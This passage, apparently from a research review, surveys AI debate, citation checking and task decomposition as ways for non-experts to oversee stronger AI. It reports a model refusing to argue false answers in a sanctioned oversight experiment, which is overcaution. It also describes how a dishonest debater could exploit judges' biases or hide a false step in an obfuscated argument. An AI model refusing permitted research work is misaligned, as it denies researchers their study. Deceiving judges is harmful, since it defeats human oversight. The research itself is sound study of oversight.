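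Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. If two AIs debate in front of it, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to consult only a tiny part of the debate, and that the size of this part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge carries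 out its simple checks without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy because it doesn't establish whether a human is a good enough judge.

### Experiments with short stories

Most tests of debate with human judges use the long stories and questions from QuALITY. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers stood in for the AIs. They read the story and wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, each with short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to decide, with the whole story on screen. The judges did best when they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments.

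Neither argument in that experiment responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges, picked for doing well in a pilot, still weren't more accurate with the arguments. They were wrong 20.7% of the time with them and 17.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the payments to favour abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without the arguments.

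These judges could consult the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than the judge of a superhuman AI would. Later experiments hid the story from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters had the story and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software certified as genuine. After each round, the judge could end the debate or take a small points penalty to continue. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one person who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

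Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other. Judges were also overconfident at the top of the scale. When they put their confidence at 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time.

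Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at deception, so judges were right more often with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They began with 30 human judges and kept 21 based on how well the judges explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. These judges made 953 judgements in the final test and were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Letting judges question the debaters did not raise their accuracy further.

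The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Given their overall accuracy of 88%, they must have been right on about 77% of the rest. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and recheck the others.

The table compares these results with how people did without arguments.

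| Experiment | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, story visible | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, story hidden | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, story hidden | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges, story hidden | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges, story hidden | 48% | 54% | 76% |

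The figures of about 50% are inferred from the judges' starting estimates, which nearly always gave the two answers nearly equal chances of being right. In the first row, abstentions count as neither right nor wrong.

The column without arguments matters because consultancy is easy to beat. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, because experimenters assign half the consultants a wrong answer to argue for. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which explains why it scored only 54%. Ordinary chatbots are not wrong on half of people's questions, so consultancy is a worst case. Debate also beat having no help by a wide margin on the hidden stories, but judges with neither the story nor any arguments can do little but guess, so nearly any honest information would help them.

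### When the judge lacks knowledge

The judges in the hidden-text experiments lacked access to the story, but could understand it once they saw the key sentences. A team at New York University tried to create a gap in knowledge instead, by asking people who could not program to judge code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to choose the one the function would produce. All five judges had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. They had a search engine but rarely used it. In each of two pilots, they judged ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used easier questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder ones and Claude 3 Opus.

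The team then dropped the project in that form. The models could not argue competently for wrong answers on the easier questions, and they made too many mistakes on both sides on the harder ones. Claude 3 Opus also refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed those hints. Judges did so well against dishonest consultants that debate had little room to improve their results. The team concluded that the set-up was not a valid test and did not count the result as evidence against debate, but it is not evidence for debate either. Today's models make far fewer coding mistakes, but their reluctance to argue for falsehoods comes from how companies train them, so greater ability may not remove it.

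Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges to test more kinds of gap between judge and debaters. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only on the reading tasks, where the judge could not see the article. Even there, the judge would have done better with the article than with the debate. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over unaided answers.

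Kenton and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which the AI argued for the answer it thought was right. When the AI argued alone, the judge was as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, the judge accepted slightly fewer of its right answers but rejected many more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy would therefore improve only if the AI were wrong often enough for the additional wrong answers rejected to outnumber the additional right answers rejected.

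*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on expert-level questions where two stronger AIs disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the researchers told the AIs to look together for the source of their disagreement and allowed them to change their minds, the judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%.

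This is better for getting right answers out of honest AIs, but much of the improvement may not involve the judge. If the AIs come to agree, the judge will nearly always accept their answer, even if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs generally follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas debate is meant to work even when one side is trying to deceive.

### Judges who already have an opinion

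Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer, but people outside the laboratory often do. Irving and colleagues worried that no argument would persuade a judge who already believed a false answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 and judges chosen for their differing beliefs. Debate made those judges more accurate, though by less than in a newer experiment on less familiar subjects.

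*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newer experiment, analysed the decisions of 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. One asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. People who believe that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft tend to choose the second answer, which is false. About half of the participants started with a false general belief of this kind. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides.

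The main result comes from 92 people who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
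| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

After a debate, people gave up 35% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so random switching doesn't seem to explain their gain in accuracy. Becoming unsure and switching at random could have raised the debate group's accuracy, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would produce, but people would then have given up about equal shares of their right and wrong answers. After consultancy, people gave up 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones, which looks like random switching, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

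The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. In two other conditions, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, the share of correct answers rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points. 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

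A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the data don't settle whether it does. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

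After the debates, these novices were far less accurate than a good chatbot. GPT-5.2, which Carro and colleagues also used as a judge, answered 84.9% of the questions correctly before reading any debate. A person who copied its answers would have scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the human judges. Debate is therefore a poor choice for a user whose AI is usually right and has no motive to mislead. It is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the AI can be trusted in this way.

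Debate often did not help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, whereas many of these models already knew the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used debate to score answers for training, found a benefit only where the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Results for model judges are therefore an uncertain guide to results for human judges, and vice versa.

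### Several judges instead of one

Combining the votes of several judges might cancel out their individual mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority's answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

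These gains of about 19 points exceed those of individual judges, partly because majority voting exaggerates any move from below 50% accuracy to above it. If three people make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 43% of the time when each person is right 45% of the time, and 65% of the time when each is right 60% of the time. The accuracy after voting is therefore more informative than the gain, and it was a few points higher than the average individual's. The researchers also formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, so nobody in them took part in a real jury.

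Small-group discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Among 127 people who talked in small groups after reading a debate, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When all the judges on an AI panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion helped AI panels only when they mixed different models.

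### Persuasive skill

Training AIs to win debates also trains them to be persuasive, which could help them mislead the judge. Julian Michael responds that the opposing AI has to point out any lies or manipulation. This works only if debating skill helps the honest side at least as much as the dishonest one.

In Khan and colleagues' story experiments with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because their arguments for right answers improved more than their arguments for wrong ones. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. But the debaters' quotations were marked to show whether they matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The models' training also favoured honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

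People did much worse in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), in which 297 people judged debates that played on a known bias in human reasoning. The 86 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest ratings, were right less than half the time. Experience of judging debates, taking part in them or solving mystery puzzles did not improve accuracy. Judges who were familiar with the bias followed it as often as those who were not.

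Confidence was a better guide in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where answers given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers. A supervisor who rechecks only the low-confidence verdicts assumes that the debaters have not learned to exploit the judge's biases. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts could encourage this exploitation, which researchers call judge hacking.

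### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also requires the judge to follow the last disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The AIs narrow their dispute to one inference. They agree that X is the only Y of Z, that there is only one Z and that each Z has only one Y, but one AI denies that there is only one X. A judge who doesn't know what X, Y and Z mean can still see that this AI is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, because a real judge might miss a hidden flaw in a step that looks logical.

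Some arguments are harder to reduce to one step. A medical judgement, for example, may rest on ten weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one AI could summarise how the evidence adds up and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

Obfuscated arguments are a more serious problem. These are long arguments with a false conclusion in which neither AI can locate the error. In the prime-number example, the opponent wins because it can count the primes in each half and see which count is wrong. But if an argument has 1,000 steps, only one of which is false, and the opponent has no method for finding it, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the false step, even though it may know that the conclusion is wrong. *An Approach to Technical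 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this, because the judge never sees the step that would expose the lie. A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that the opponent rejects, but would then also reject long honest arguments.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate as a reply. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without identifying the false step. The protocol is a theoretical design, and the experiments with human judges described above all used simpler forms of debate.

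Even a protocol that solved this problem would need a capable enough judge. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. The complexity result assumes such a judge, and nobody has established the minimum for people judging a field they don't know. The closest evidence is from Carro and colleagues' novices, who were still wrong about two times in five after reading a debate. The questions they judged were about single facts and needed no long chain of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would judge a proof, a diagnosis or a legal argument.

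## Citations and quoted evidence

In the later story debates, software confirmed that the debaters' quotations matched the text, so judges could trust the quoted words even when they doubted the argument. People who use ordinary chatbots usually get links instead. To check one, they must open the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it supports the claim and whether the source is reliable. Finding the passage mostly takes time, but the two decisions can take expertise.

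A citation can fail in three ways. Suppose the surgeon's chatbot cites a web page for its claim that no tax is due on the mother's house.

| Failure | In the surgeon's case | How a reader could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The page does not exist | Open the link |
| Unsupported claim | The page is real, but it exempts only gifts made at least seven years before death | Read the passage and compare it with the answer |
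| Unsound source | The page wrongly lists all gifts as exempt | Know the law, or know which publishers to trust |

Anyone can tell when a link doesn't work. A layperson can also notice when a cited passage doesn't support a claim, if the answer and the passage are both in plain language. An unreliable source is much harder to detect because the answer agrees with it. A reader who doesn't know the subject has to judge the publisher, much as Goldman's layperson has to judge an expert.

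### How often the cited page supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents, which search many pages and write a report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests of such agents. In the first, on 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. In the second, on 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks, scoring rules and models differ too much to combine these results into a single error rate.

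*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found fewer failures in seven newer set-ups. Citations failed to support the claim in 6.4% of cases when the model had read only the snippets in its search results, and in 2.3% when it had opened the page it cited.

For someone trying to catch errors, it matters more whether the bad citations belong to the wrong answers, and in this test they usually did. Of 33 citations for out-of-date answers, 27 did not support the claim, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. A careful reader who found that a citation didn't support its claim would have had good reason to reject the answer. But the only errors in the test were out-of-date answers, which a current page can easily contradict. A mistaken diagnosis or legal argument may be harder to catch by checking citations.

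*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that factual accuracy fell as research agents searched more, while surface measures of their citations stayed stable. A reader who only glanced at the references would have seen no sign of the decline.

An audit that checks only whether the cited page supports the answer would also pass a page that is wrong. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines on 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that they cited pages that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, and detectors make mistakes. But if a page repeats a language model's error, citing it makes the error look independently confirmed.

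Many chatbot answers include no link that readers can use to check them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. Of the answers that qualified for the analysis, 31.9% attributed information to a source, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on just 1% of visits. Many searches are trivial, so people did not need to click every time. But clicks were also rare in a small study where the task was to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers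 from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). This rate overstates real checking, because the researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check.

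People describe themselves as more careful than those results suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% reported verifying its answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Both sets of results can be true, since someone who checks one answer a month can honestly report checking sometimes. One interviewee said they would probably skip the sources if they were rushed.

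Researchers skip checks too, although working with references is part of their job. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors admitted copying reference details into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

Even very informative citations are of limited use when people rarely check them. In the test with out-of-date answers, a perfect reader who opened every citation would have found a mismatch for 27 of the 33 answers (82%). A perfect reader who opened one in ten at random would have found a mismatch for about 8%. People could catch more errors by opening links mainly when an answer is wrong, but Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended more on people's opinion of chatbots than on the answer.

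### Trust in citations that people haven't read

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of US adults, as part of an experiment with 4,927 people. Adding references raised trust by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Trust was about the same when they replaced one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one, and they found no evidence that participants noticed the bad links. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those without.

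The effect on trust is very small. The other links still worked, so someone who opened one would have found nothing wrong. The experiment measured trust, which is only loosely related to reliance. References raised trust more among people with less education. That may mean novices are more susceptible to references, but general education is a poor measure of whether someone knows the subject of a particular question.

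Ding and colleagues showed some participants links taken at random from answers to other people's questions. Even these random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). This suggests that a glance at a link's address can be enough to expose an irrelevant source, but the people who checked may have been more suspicious from the start.

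*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues that people who treat the presence of a citation as evidence that an answer is correct miss the chance to spot a discrepancy. Computer code shown as evidence can have the same effect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), Law, Li and colleagues asked 90 people to rate the accuracy of ten correct claims about visitors to an online shop. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), the average rating was 0.93 without any explanation and 2.44 when the claims came with the code behind them. Yet 17 of the 30 people who saw the code were beginners at coding or had never done any. The extra trust did no harm here because all the claims were true, but many of these participants probably could not have followed the code well enough to justify that trust.

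In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues found that source and confidence labels had only small effects on how people saw a chatbot. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was right.

### What physicians did with the evidence

When dermatology physicians did read the evidence in an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, an AI assistant raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answered multiple-choice questions using the passages it found. The 46 physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

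Across the 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The table separates cases where following CORA would have helped from cases where it would have done harm.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 93 of 121 adopted CORA's answer (76.9%) | 17 of 50 adopted it (34.0%) |
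| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 8 of 23 kept their own answer (34.8%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92.0%) |

Physicians were much worse at telling CORA's right answers from its wrong ones when a source seemed supportive. In those cases, they gave up 77% of their own wrong answers and 65% of their right ones, compared with 34% and 8% when no source seemed supportive.

Following advice that seemed supported was still sensible on average, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the table where a source seemed supportive. But the sources also seemed supportive in 23 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage on the right disease or drug from one that established the answer. A passage that is only on the right topic can make a wrong answer more dangerous than one with no support,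 because it gives the physician a reason to abandon a correct judgement.

The fall in resistance from 92.0% to 34.8% rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 79–100% and 17–53%, but they don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its cause is less certain because the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive, and physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. Someone already inclined to accept the answer may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall improvement.

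Chanda and colleagues made some of the checking easier than it would be in ordinary use. They put the passages on the screen, highlighted relevant sentences and required a judgement on every source. They also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so physicians could not defer to a famous title. Even then, physicians trained in the field mistook apparent support for real support. Novices would probably find the checking harder and would less often have a correct answer of their own to rely on.

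### Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations

An AI can show the relevant passage instead of a link, or explain in its own words what the source means. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these aids in a study of 80 online participants, 16 in each group. Participants judged the truth of Wikipedia-based claims that other people had written to mislead. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the explanations from the same ten passages shown to the passage group, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

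| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and scored 59% without help. They took about a minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. The main advantage of passages was that they did not mislead people as explanations did when the AI was wrong. In those cases, explanations made people less accurate than having no help, while passages made them 5 points more accurate, a gain that could easily be chance with such small groups.

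Adding passages to an explanation did not restore that advantage, although participants spent longer reading. Explanations mislead partly because the AI can misreport its evidence. In one of the two-sided explanations, ChatGPT defended a false claim by citing Wikipedia as evidence that Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins among baseball managers, when he ranked fifth. A reader with the relevant sentence could check his ranking without knowing anything about baseball.

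Irons, Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). Their participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the whole article, and worked faster. People who saw AI explanations were also fast, but missed more errors.

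The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model not instructed to justify every answer might have helped more. But other results were similar. Jain and colleagues' quotations raised accuracy with no visible drawback when their assistant was wrong, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced over-reliance, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

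Explanations did better on logic problems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. With explanations, they answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong correctly, the best result of the four kinds of help tested. This is probably because the questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the question. In a fact-checking task, readers have much less to check an explanation against if they don't have the source.

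### When reading can replace expertise

Answers are much easier to check when the evidence is next to them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts an AI fact-checker whose evidence they could open with a click in the same window. Participants consistently relied on the evidence, though less often when they also had an AI explanation. In an early trial with five people, participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task from judging the claim to deciding whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a time limit. So people who are reluctant to follow links may still be interested in evidence.

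Law and colleagues made technical claims easier to access and read with a chatbot that showed the steps behind each number in a small panel, without code. In one example, the answer gave email's share of traffic among visitors aged 45 to 70, but the steps never selected that age group. A person who can't program could notice the missing step. In a second experiment with 90 new participants, people rated wrong claims as less accurate when they saw these panels than when they saw code or no explanation. But the system had already marked the errors in red, so the experiment does not show that participants could have found them alone.

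Reading the evidence is most likely to be enough to check an answer when a short passage states the answer directly and comes from a source the reader has good reason to trust. Examples include the location of a study and a manager's rank. Reading is less likely to be enough when the reader must combine several passages or apply a general rule to a particular case. Irons and colleagues suggest that readers may need the whole document for more complex answers, even though excerpts are faster.

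A genuine quotation can also leave out a condition that changes the answer. If the surgeon's chatbot quoted only a sentence exempting gifts from tax, the quotation would match the page and seem to settle the question. The seven-year condition might be in the next paragraph, which the surgeon would have no reason to read.

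## Breaking a question into parts a layperson can judge

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones that the judge can answer. The surgeon can't say whether tax is due on the house, but can find out when the mother gave it away and compare that date with a rule. If people can judge every part of an answer, they may be able to judge the whole.

### Iterated amplification

Ought, a research organisation that studies how machine learning could support reasoning, uses the term "factored cognition" for reasoning in which many people do small, mostly independent tasks without knowing the big picture. A thought experiment in its *Factored Cognition* project shows what splitting a question this way might achieve. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which isn't long enough to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. But you can hand tasks to 100 assistants, who are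 as able as you, also have 15 minutes each, and report back instantly. If each of them has 100 assistants too, another 10,000 people are working on the question.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a way of training AI, called iterated amplification:

1. A person breaks a question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions.
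3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with copies of the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person answers easy questions without its help and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model for the easy parts of harder questions. The model can keep learning as long as the person and several copies of the model together do better than one copy alone.

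Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can judge the designs at a glance, and it takes about ten years to see how a system turns out. But a person could ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person would still have to decide how much disruption a cheaper design is worth, and the model is supposed to learn those value judgements too.

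Christiano and colleagues tested this approach on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split the questions. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the right answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can break up real problems.

### Two conditions for a useful split

Iterated amplification uses decomposition to produce answers, but a judge can also use decomposition to check an answer an AI has given. This works if the judge is competent to assess each part and if correct parts guarantee a correct whole.

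Suppose someone asks who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. An AI answers Franklin Roosevelt and supports the answer with two claims, that Pelosi was born in 1940 and that Roosevelt won the 1940 election. Anyone can look up both, and if both are true, the answer must be right.

Now suppose the surgeon's chatbot supports its claim that no tax is due with two other parts: the mother gave the house away nine years before she died, and gifts made at least seven years before death are exempt. The surgeon checks the deed and the tax authority's website, and both parts are true. But suppose that, under another rule, the exemption doesn't apply if the giver goes on living in the house, and the mother never moved out. Tax is then due, even though the surgeon checked both parts correctly.

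The chatbot could complete the argument by adding a third part, that no other rule applies to this gift. But only someone who knows tax law could judge that part, so the split would fail the first condition. In many fields, much of an expert's knowledge is about what else could matter, and that is hard to break into parts a layperson can judge.

Even when both conditions roughly hold, small mistakes add up. Suppose a judge accepts each true part of an answer 95% of the time, and rejects the whole answer if any part looks wrong. If the answer has ten parts and the mistakes are independent, the judge will accept only about 60% of right answers (0.95¹⁰). Splitting an answer into more parts may make each part easier to judge, but it gives the judge more chances to reject a right answer.

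### Ought's experiments with people who saw one part

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each person continued from the notes and code of the people before them. They started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line bug was still in the code at the end.

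One participant recalled making the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. But the players were inexperienced at working this way and spread thinly over the problems, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what a well-planned division of the work could achieve.

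A later experiment was closer to checking an AI's answer. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write a claim about each one, either true or false. The experts backed each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations meant to undermine them. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the smaller ones were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

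This procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, so it was right 69% of the time. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and two other rules it reported were right 59% and 55% of the time. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Under one of those other rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so had no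 way to point out the gap in the argument.

One way to look for such gaps is to check the whole answer as well as its parts. The AI checker in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) repeatedly splits a solution in two and searches for errors in the full text and in every piece.

### Repairing and checking code in pieces

The best evidence that decomposition can help less skilled people comes from programming. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recruited 11 expert programmers and 19 non-experts, who could solve medium-level problems on the practice website LeetCode but rarely hard ones. Participants tried to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Each program had failed at least one test.

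They worked on either the original program or a version that a model had split into short functions, each with a description of its purpose. Software compared the two versions' outputs on test cases to check that the split had not changed what the program did.

| Programs fully repaired | Original version | Split version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

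With the split version, non-experts repaired slightly more programs than experts did without it. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass 68% of the tests on average. The split version helped mainly on the hard problems.

These gains depended on how the model split the programs. Wen and colleagues first recorded people repairing different splits of the same program and asked what had helped or hindered them. They scored each split by its "assistive value":

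assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

A split scores highly if people repair most of the program early in the session. The model then learned from a few pairs of better and worse splits. Putting every loop and condition into its own function helped people less.

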